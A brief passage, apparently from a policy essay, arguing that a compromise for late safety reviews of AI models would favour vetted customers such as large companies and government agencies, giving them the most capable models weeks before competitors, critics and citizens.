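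Even the compromise for late reviews favours the vetted customers, who would mostly be large companies and government agencies. If reviews often ran late, these customers would get the most capable models weeks before their competitors, critics and citizens did, and would have little reason to complain about the delay.
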